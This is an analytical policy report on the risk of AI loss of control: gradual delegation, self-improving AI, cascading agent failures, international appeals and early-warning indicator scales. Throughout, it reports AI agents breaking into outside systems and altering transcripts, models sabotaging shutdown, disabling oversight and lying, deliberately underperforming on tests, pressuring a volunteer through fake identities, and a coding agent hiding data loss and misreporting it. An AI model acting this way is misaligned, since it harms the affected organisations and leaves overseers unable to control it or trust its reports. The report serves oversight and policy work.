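A handover would begin with decisions that make sense one at a time. A benefits office might let an AI system sort claims, then approve the simple ones, then approve nearly all of them. The government would see lower costs and shorter queues. It could still decide which claims need a human decision, but it would be under pressure not to. The NDTV Profit opinion column *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* argues that companies that refuse to automate may lose to those that do, so people may give up control because doing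 so is profitable.

In the next stage, staff would approve whatever the system proposed, and the people who knew how to do the work without it would retire. There is some evidence of this at a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. In a clinical study, doctors who had used AI to find tumours for several months became about 6 per cent worse at finding them without it. A government could keep trained staff and run a service without AI for a day to see whether it still works.

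By the last stage, switching the system off would stop the payments, and nobody could run the office by hand. The government would still have the legal authority to intervene, but doing so would cause great disruption while it rebuilt the capacity it had lost.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace a system and institutions that can change course. Gradual loss of control is therefore easier to reverse than a breakout until late in the process, but it is much harder to notice because no single event would reveal it. Stix and colleagues leave it out of their scale because its outcome is too uncertain for them to estimate a cost. Governments that plan only for incidents would miss it. To detect it, they would need to check regularly whether people can still do the work they delegate to AI.

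### AI that builds its successors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its preliminary report of July, describes how AI could speed up its own development. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI faster, and the Panel adds that systems that might outsmart people would be harder to control.

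At first, AI writes code and runs experiments while researchers choose the questions and check the answers. A government can follow this through benchmarks and company statements, and can ask companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Later, AI produces more than people can read, so they check only samples. From outside, the main sign might be that new models arrive more quickly. A government could require a person to approve each major training run.

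The danger grows when a model designs both the training and the tests for its successor. A flaw in the first model could then pass to the second, and the tests might miss it because the first model wrote them. A government would probably not learn of this unless the company told it. According to the Panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Independent testing would help only while outside experts could still understand the model. After that, a government could order the company to stop training but could not judge whether the existing models were safe to keep running.

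Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the safety-relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for people's combined ability to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap between them widens. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula cannot be used to predict when control will fail. A widening gap can still be safe if the safeguards have a large enough margin, and a constant gap can be dangerous. A government can slow the growth in capability or speed up the work on control, but it cannot tell how large the gap is by measuring capability alone.

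### Failures that spread between agents

A crisis could also come from many agents that each do roughly what their owners wanted. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, groups of agents can go wrong by failing to coordinate, coming into conflict or colluding. Testing agents one at a time cannot find these problems.

If many banks use agents built on the same model, bad data could lead one agent to sell, and others could treat the falling price as a warning and sell too. Regulators would see sharp price movements at several firms with no obvious cause, and could halt trading at that point. If the agents also manage payments and credit, the disruption could spread to businesses that do no trading. Officials would then have to work out which agents to stop, because stopping all of them would cut off services that were working properly. Hindustan Times reports that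 Stuart Russell thinks loss of control "could easily occur in financial markets".

An attacker could start the same process. In tests cited by the Panel, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents would read, and up to 84 per cent of attempts got the agents to run malicious commands. Such misuse could become loss of control if agents passed the instructions on to one another and nobody could recall them.

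In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This path is therefore harder to manage, because each government might see a small local fault while none of them sees the larger failure.

### What the evidence says about likelihood

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control in their strict sense. In one laboratory test, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. On ability tests, models scored worse than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. These behaviours were mostly crude, and the models usually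 failed in basic ways or got caught.

The Safety Report's evidence stops in December 2025, and its finding that agents could not work alone for long is now out of date because of the OpenAI agents. The rest of its judgement has held up better, since no known system has survived a determined effort to shut it down everywhere. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that present capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the Safety Report for this, so it adds no newer evidence.

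The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. These findings do not establish how likely a disaster is, because the lack of a guarantee is compatible with both a very small risk and a very large one.

Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", and they find too little evidence to tell whether today's AI behaviour would develop into loss of control. The Panel's September brief, written after the OpenAI incident, does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe case either.

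*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic review of the experiments. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three of its authors separately rated whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

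They rate the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards a risk but has serious flaws. The rating is not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. Deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication point in opposite directions. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a critic of that organisation might have expected a stronger verdict. The authors also think their sample favours striking results, which makes the verdict more cautious still.

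Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible, but Bengio and colleagues write in the Safety Report that models now regularly recognise tests. The findings conflict partly because Uuk and colleagues covered only models released up to mid-2025, and partly because the studies could not separate real self-knowledge from memorised facts. The Safety Report's finding matters more to governments, because a model that recognises a test can spoil the results whether or not it has real self-knowledge.

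### Why experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yoshua Bengio says science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Russell asks how people could keep power forever over systems far more powerful than themselves.

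John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more sceptical. He told Anadolu that the scenario in which AI rapidly grows beyond human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He sees the incidents as cases of misalignment and suspects that companies exaggerate them because publicity attracts investment. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, disagrees and points to the growing number of incidents. The evidence supports Thickstun's description of the present, but that description leaves open what more capable systems would do.

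Stix and colleagues make the strongest claim about the future. They expect competition to push AI into more important work with wider access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever and must keep the state of vulnerability from ever leading to an actual loss of control.

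The argument gives a reason to prepare, but it is a weak forecast. Given unlimited time, almost anything whose risk never falls to zero will eventually happen. Stix and colleagues give no date or probability for any particular scenario, and their conclusion would hold even if people contained the threat before it became a catastrophe.

These positions rest on different assumptions about how AI will develop, including how fast. The Safety Report treats a slowdown, a steady pace and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as all plausible. The sceptical view that AI will never gain the necessary abilities has become harder to defend this year, because agents have already done things that many of the tests in the reports suggested they could not.

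Experts also differ on whether a capable system would tend to seek power. Some argue that it may, even if no one intends it, because more resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this can happen but deny that every capable AI must do so. The OpenAI agents sought access and computing power to pass a test, which fits the first argument, although OpenAI had trained them to be unusually persistent.

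Events in 2026 most weakened the assumption that monitoring will catch problems in time. OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw shows that monitoring is unreliable today, but not that it must remain so. The least tested assumption is that a disaster could become permanent. No incident comes close to settling this question, on which those who fear extinction disagree with those who expect damaging accidents.

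### Acting before the evidence is complete

Both reports describe what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the evidence governments need may arrive too late to use. Maria Ressa, who chairs the Panel with Bengio, made the same point at the launch, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

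There is a serious case against acting early. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments could lock in ineffective or harmful measures, and that keeping AI out of critical services could deprive people of benefits. The Panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and finds that they rarely include any measurement of their effects, so another rule may add paperwork without adding safety. Thickstun thinks OpenAI could benefit from regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre of oversight. Uuk and colleagues caution regulators with small budgets against diverting money from risks with stronger evidence.

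Uuk and colleagues point out that some of the most important evidence may never be available, because no responsible researcher would let an AI system try to spread across the open internet to find out whether it could. A government that insists on realistic proof of such abilities would have to wait for an accident. Loss of control may also look less proven than simpler risks even when it is equally dangerous, so Uuk and colleagues want regulators to adjust the standard of proof to the type of risk.

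The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests tests that use realistic tasks, better tools for examining models' internal workings, and continued monitoring after release. These measures are easier to justify than a ban because they produce evidence as well as protection, and a government can drop them if they prove useless. They would be worth funding even if Thickstun is right, since the same tests also reveal security flaws and possible misuse. Expensive measures that are hard to undo, such as shutting down large data centres or excluding AI from whole industries, need stronger evidence that a particular danger is close.

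## Who has called for human control of AI, and what did they ask for?

Governments first signed a joint warning about control of advanced AI in November 2023. At Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm through misuse or "unintended issues of control". According to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, the signatories saw particular risk in biotechnology and cybersecurity. They promised to study the dangers together but set no rules.

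The Centre wanted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to go further, and urged governments to prohibit AI agents that make long-term plans until somebody had proved them safe. Governments did not take up the idea. Instead, 16 companies promised to publish risk thresholds, which each would set for itself, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Scientists had meanwhile begun their own talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together researchers from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they listed things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called for every country to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and for those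 authorities to draw up a global contingency plan. They also proposed an international body to ensure that states took minimum precautions, such as registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning levels that trigger a response. This came closer to a plan for loss of control than any earlier appeal, but the scientists spoke for themselves and did not commit any government to it.

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which warned that many experts expect "meaningful human control" to become harder to exert in the coming years. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning AI uses and behaviour that would be banned everywhere, with strong enforcement. Critics asked which red lines they wanted, and the organisers replied that choosing them was the next step. The deadline is weeks away, and governments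 have not reached such an agreement.

### The leaders' Call of 21 September

The summer's incidents brought heads of government into the debate. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement of about a page. They refer to AI systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, but they name no company. They mainly demand that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", without defining any of the three terms. "Control" presumably includes the power to stop a system, which is part of the UN Panel's definition, but the leaders never mention stopping one.

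They then make requests of three groups. They ask companies for transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. It is unclear what "mandatory" means in a request to companies, since only a government can oblige a company to test. The leaders may want legislation, or they may only want each company to require testing in its own rules.

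The timing of the tests is a more serious problem. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test that mostly used a model OpenAI never meant to release, so a company could do everything the leaders ask for before deployment and still have the same kind of accident. The Call also does not define "sufficient access", so a company could argue that METR's six days at OpenAI were sufficient.

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and more transparency, including shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They do not say who should report, to whom or how quickly. The word "serious" could also exclude the most useful warnings, because a government could reasonably leave out a harmless failed attempt like the one on 8 May. The request also covers access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in all regions, which matters to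 signatories such as Kenya and South Africa.

The leaders' request to UN member states is their most ambitious and most tentative. They ask states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Under this wording, states would meet when a model reached a certain capability, even if it had done no harm. The escape of a model below the threshold would not trigger a meeting. The leaders do not say who would set the thresholds.

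### What the leaders left out

The 22 political leaders repeat in writing a warning from scientists and executives that AI could develop faster than people can manage its risks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had gone further and publicly called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

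The Call also sets no deadline, although the red lines campaigners had set one a year earlier. Nobody would face a penalty for ignoring the Call. It is weaker than the Venice statement on emergencies because it contains no emergency plan and no request that companies be able to shut down their systems.

The wording is probably vague because that made it easier to get signatures. Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates rarely agree on how to regulate technology, and a text with penalties or a pause would probably have lost some of them. The Call shows that concern about control extends well beyond the countries that build frontier models, though these governments might not accept a binding rule.

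The Call's original 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Press reports often give the number of countries as 22, which is the number of names. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The original list included none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and so neither the United States nor China, whose companies build most frontier models. The Call remains open to other leaders.

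### The Security Council meeting

The 15-member UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, took up the subject two days later at a meeting called by France. It had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A European diplomat told Reuters that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war (*AI leaders to brief UN*, The Straits Times).

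Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke first. The clearest agreement of the day was on cross-border incident reporting, which three of the four asked for in some form. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for fast and accurate reporting, and for secure channels where governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, common tests for loss of control, and a narrow agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought every country could support.

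Delangue cared most about openness. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, records like the transcripts METR studied, so that others could learn from an attack. This would have helped his own company, which spent days not knowing whose agents had broken in. But full traces can contain stolen passwords and a usable account of how the attack worked, so the requirement would need rules on who may read them.

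The speakers disagreed about speed and responsibility. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. That test is stricter than anything in the leaders' Call, and OpenAI's monitoring in July would have struggled to pass it. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). His promise covers releases, but Anthropic's agents had reached other companies' systems during tests.

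Bengio denied that competition leaves companies no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and staff to the others, which is why executives ask for common rules. Bengio's reply is still fair to the extent that each company decides how much risk to take in its own laboratory. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, a much stricter measure than the leaders had requested.

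Delangue worried about fear of AI, saying that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could lead to bad decisions. He saw a greater danger in a few companies or countries having powerful AI that everyone else lacks, and he considered open-source tools part of the answer. His company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American models had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Delangue has a business interest here because Hugging Face hosts open models, but the example still shows that a rule meant to limit dangerous AI can also limit the people defending against it.

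Several governments supported the companies' request for international rules. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks must keep pace with AI's abilities, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, also reports that Russia's deputy ambassador said the first step in reducing the risks was to ensure human control over what AI does, but that each state should decide on those controls for itself.

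The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, as the Polish radio station RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. A binding resolution was never likely, because the United States opposed global rules and held a veto.

### Inspections and emergency shutdown

Two days after the Council met, scientists, lawmakers and campaigners at a conference in New York called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, El Cronista reported. The leaders' Call contains neither, although its request for verification could lead to inspections. AI Safety Connect organised the conference and holds such meetings every six months, alternating between AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

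They based their case on the summer's incidents. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI argued that the world had avoided a major catastrophe through luck, or because the agents were pursuing very specific goals. The second explanation fits the OpenAI case, where the agents were trying to pass a test, but it offers limited reassurance because people will give agents other goals. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, also raised the problem of AI that builds its own successors.

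Moës also suggested a way forward that does not depend on the United States government. He argued that strict rules in California and the European Union will shape the models everyone uses, because training a frontier model costs too much for companies to build a separate one for each market. This is plausible for products but less so for the events that prompted the conference, because the EU's AI Act probably does not cover accidents during testing.

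Inspections are harder to design than to call for, because an inspector needs a legal right to enter a data centre and enough skill to recognise a dangerous experiment. Emergency shutdown also depends on who may order it, and a company, its government and a foreign government whose hospitals are under attack could disagree about that.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron then tried to get companies and governments to sign the same promises. About 50 people joined his 9 November meeting, in Paris or by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, both signed.

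The declaration changed as it circulated. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six countries but ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. It also lists four civil society signatories, including AI Safety Connect and Bengio's organisation, LawZero. It calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add verification, which brings the declaration closer to what Amodei and the 22 leaders had asked for.

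The declaration's most important promise is that developers will build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This fills a gap in the leaders' Call, whose testing requirement stopped at deployment. But the promise covers only operations within the developers' control, so it would not apply to a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, the case emergency planners fear most.

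The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They want to share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and about "precursor signals" of serious harm, which could include the failed breakout of 8 May. The details are much weaker, as the signatories only "recognise the value" of strengthening existing reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments make whistleblowers a firmer promise of confidential channels and protection from retaliation. People in the position of the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents in May could use such a channel to report what they saw.

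Developers also agree to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition under which a company could often refuse. The signatories intend to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. This would be useful on its own, because governments could compare models without relying on each company's presentation.

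The signatories accept the principle that everyone in the AI industry is accountable according to their role. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This partly answers critics who say that talk of misaligned models distracts from company liability, but it does not change any law.

Another weakness is that the promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise is only as strong as those standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the US federal government does not want new rules specifically for AI. California and the EU do have rules, so the promise commits these companies to something, but to much less than the word "strict" suggests.

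*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. The signatories set no shared limit on acceptable risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The criticism is justified, because a company could build a shutdown mechanism, never test it, and still claim to have kept its word. The Paris text is still more useful than the September Call for dealing with loss of control, because companies signed it and some of the promises are specific enough for an outsider to check.

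Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to give AI a leading place in Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The United States and China are both members, so this would put the subject before their governments.

### How the appeals compare

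None of these appeals is legally binding, and none defines human control precisely enough for an investigator to say whether a company had lost it.

| Appeal | What it says about control | Who should act | Warning | Reporting | Shutdown | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement, 2024 | Losing it could be catastrophic | States | Tripwires | Model registration and disclosure | Only a general contingency plan | A body to coordinate national authorities |
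| Red lines appeal, 2025 | "Meaningful" control will get harder | Governments, by the end of 2026 | No | No | No | Enforcement, with no body named |
| September Call, 2026 | Human direction, oversight and control | Companies, governments, UN members | States meet when models cross thresholds | Serious incidents | No | To be explored |
| AI Safety Connect, 2026 | Incidents show it is already slipping | Policymakers | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, in emergencies | Inspections, with no body named |
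| Paris declaration, 2026 | Loss of control is a risk of autonomy and misalignment | The governments and companies that signed | Rapid alerts, including early signals | Serious incidents, details open | Yes, by developers | Only a possible cooperation mechanism |

### The American position

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was well ahead of China and that he would not stifle a technology that could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His government would encourage AI and watch it closely through the Department of Justice.

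Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, explained the reasoning to the Security Council the next day. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that elected representatives in each country should legislate for their own people and that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. He pointed to what the United States already does, including working with leading laboratories on testing, setting up clearing houses to coordinate fixes for software weaknesses, and using existing criminal law. Kratsios spoke throughout of "superintelligence" because Trump had announced a day earlier that the government would use this word for AI. Researchers usually reserve it for systems far more able than people, so American statements about superintelligence may now refer to AI in general.

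The US position predates the incidents of summer 2026, which did not change it. Kratsios told a UN meeting in 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

Kratsios made a good argument to the Council. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he wanted international bodies to help countries build their own expertise. The 22 leaders ask for much the same when they call for scientific capacity in every region. Voters can also remove a national government that regulates badly, but not an international agency. Japan, which signed the Paris declaration, partly agrees with Kratsios. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states may oversee models in different ways.

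National rules work less well when the harm crosses a border. On the day Kratsios spoke, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. Australian voters have no say over how an American company runs its tests. If the United States does not regulate those tests, Australia can only protect its own systems and hope to be warned.

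### The Chinese position

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, a position closer to Europe's than to that of the United States. China already has binding rules on algorithms and training data. It also requires labels on AI-generated content, though these do not help an operator stop an agent.

In dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, Fu also accuses "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and warns that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards. He says AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. For China, then, international cooperation on AI includes access to the technology as well as safety, and Beijing would resist a proposal that seemed to preserve the American lead.

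That helps to explain why China has not offered to slow down. Fu wanted countries to "attach equal importance to development and security", which leaves little room for a pause. China's concern about control predates the current dispute, since it warned the Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", but it wants to control AI while continuing to develop it. Washington and Beijing therefore both refuse to slow down, even though Washington rejects global governance and Beijing promotes its own version of it.

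When President Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September, he called for more communication and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it serve public welfare, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Trump said the two sides would hold important discussions on AI. Before the meeting, their officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Both governments could accept such a system without giving up anything they had said at the UN, because it would need neither a global regulator nor a slowdown.

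## What signs could give early warning?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to notify each other of AI incidents will help only if somebody notices the incidents in time. Early warning depends on warning indicators, which are observable signs that loss of control is becoming more likely or has begun. In 2026 such signs often existed before anyone acted on them, as at OpenAI in May and June. Officials and companies need to know how reliable each sign is and when to act on a doubtful one.

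### Four places to look

Capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries, can give the earliest warning because a developer can run them before anyone uses the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking skills of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 did far better than an earlier model on most of the tests, including ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke out. Officials can use such results to identify which models could defeat a weak sandbox, but not which models would try. Scores also tend to rise with each generation, so this sign is nearly always present.

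Testers can also put a model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that these simulations must be realistic enough to indicate what a model would do in similar real situations. In one experiment cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a task and tried to shut down its environment partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers stated more clearly that the shutdown took priority, some models still sabotaged it, though less often.

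Behaviour in real use is stronger evidence because nobody staged it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects cases that users posted online. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop. Another, whose operator had revoked its access to a chat service, took over a different agent's account. Companies hold more evidence of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR drew on non-public information from four of them for its dozens of cases.

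Finally, an agent can leave traces outside the company that runs it. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over four and a half days. The messages on the German wiki are another such trace. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that outside researchers found them and that the activity had started in May. This is firmer support for the case than the OECD's AI-written summary. A company cannot easily withhold such traces, but they appear only after the agent has acted outside the company's systems.

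The clearest signs of danger therefore tend to appear after something has gone wrong. The earliest signs are the weakest evidence, but a sensible warning system would use them to decide which models and tests to watch more closely.

### The seven indicators in the IST framework

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack, such as moving troops, and watched for them. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the think tank IST applied this method to AI. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour chosen in advance to watch for, from an indication, a documented case of that behaviour. They chose seven indicators after discussions with AI companies and researchers and after two tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse their decisions in an invented crisis.

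| Indicator | What the AI system does | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues a conflicting goal while appearing to comply | Gaps in its recorded reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the person it is dealing with |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use |
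| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access or tools beyond its limits | Odd permission requests, connections or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal | Success by harmful methods, failure in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour | Subtle changes in truthfulness, unlogged changes to the model |

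Resource acquisition is the easiest sign to check, because computers record connections and permissions. Scheming is much harder to check, because an observer has to infer a goal from behaviour. The categories also overlap, so a single lie to an operator could count as deception, scheming and self-preservation. This matters because the warning levels partly depend on how many indicators appear together.

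Some of the evidence fits its category only loosely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure code written by AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Many of those flaws could be ordinary mistakes that human programmers also make. If such mistakes count, this indicator will always be present and so cannot serve as a warning.

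### The warning levels

The IST scale has six levels, numbered from 0 to 5, with a colour for each.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline (white) | AI systems operate normally, with no indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low (green) | Indications appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium (yellow) | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use |
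| 3, high (orange) | Real incidents show a consistent pattern, two or more indicators occur in the same system, or the signs become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe (red) | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur in one case, a system conceals its behaviour strategically or undermines safety mechanisms, or measurable harm occurs |
| 5, emergency (black) | Containment and correction fail and harm occurs at scale, or a system pursues its own objectives with effects that spread through critical infrastructure |

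Tkeshelashvili and colleagues join many of the criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet. The most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. They explained in an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology that people can still intervene and reverse the situation at Level 3, while that ability may start to break down at Level 4. They did not say which level applied in February. They also left the response to each level for later publications, so an official who hears that the world has reached Level 3 would know that the situation is serious but not how to respond.

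They also acknowledge that AI might escape control in ways nobody has thought to watch for, that a system that reaches Level 4 may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond.

### Where the OpenAI incident belongs on the scale

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the OpenAI break-in at Level 2, together with the incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, because agents had acted on real systems and all the cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

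Level 2 looks too low by the scale's wording. The same analysis found two indicators in the OpenAI case, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and two in one system are enough for Level 3. It found three in the most serious UK case, where an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, but having three indicators in one case meets a Level 4 criterion.

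METR published its findings about altered transcripts 20 days later, which adds evidence of concealment to the OpenAI case. The theft of data and credentials was also measurable harm. However, Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI eventually stopped the model, so people could still reverse the situation. Level 3 fits best if reversibility is the deciding criterion, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest it should be.

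Without that test, Level 4 is too easy to reach. The coding agent that wiped a company's production database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss, and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in that case. Because it also involved concealment and harm, it meets much of the Level 4 wording. Yet they describe it as isolated and quickly contained, and rating it as severe would leave little room on the scale for worse cases.

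The August analysis also identified three conditions that all the summer's incidents shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The seven indicators don't cover such conditions because they all describe the system's behaviour. But a company can check its test environment for these conditions before any agent misbehaves, so such checks may be the easiest early warning to get.

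### What the public record can reveal

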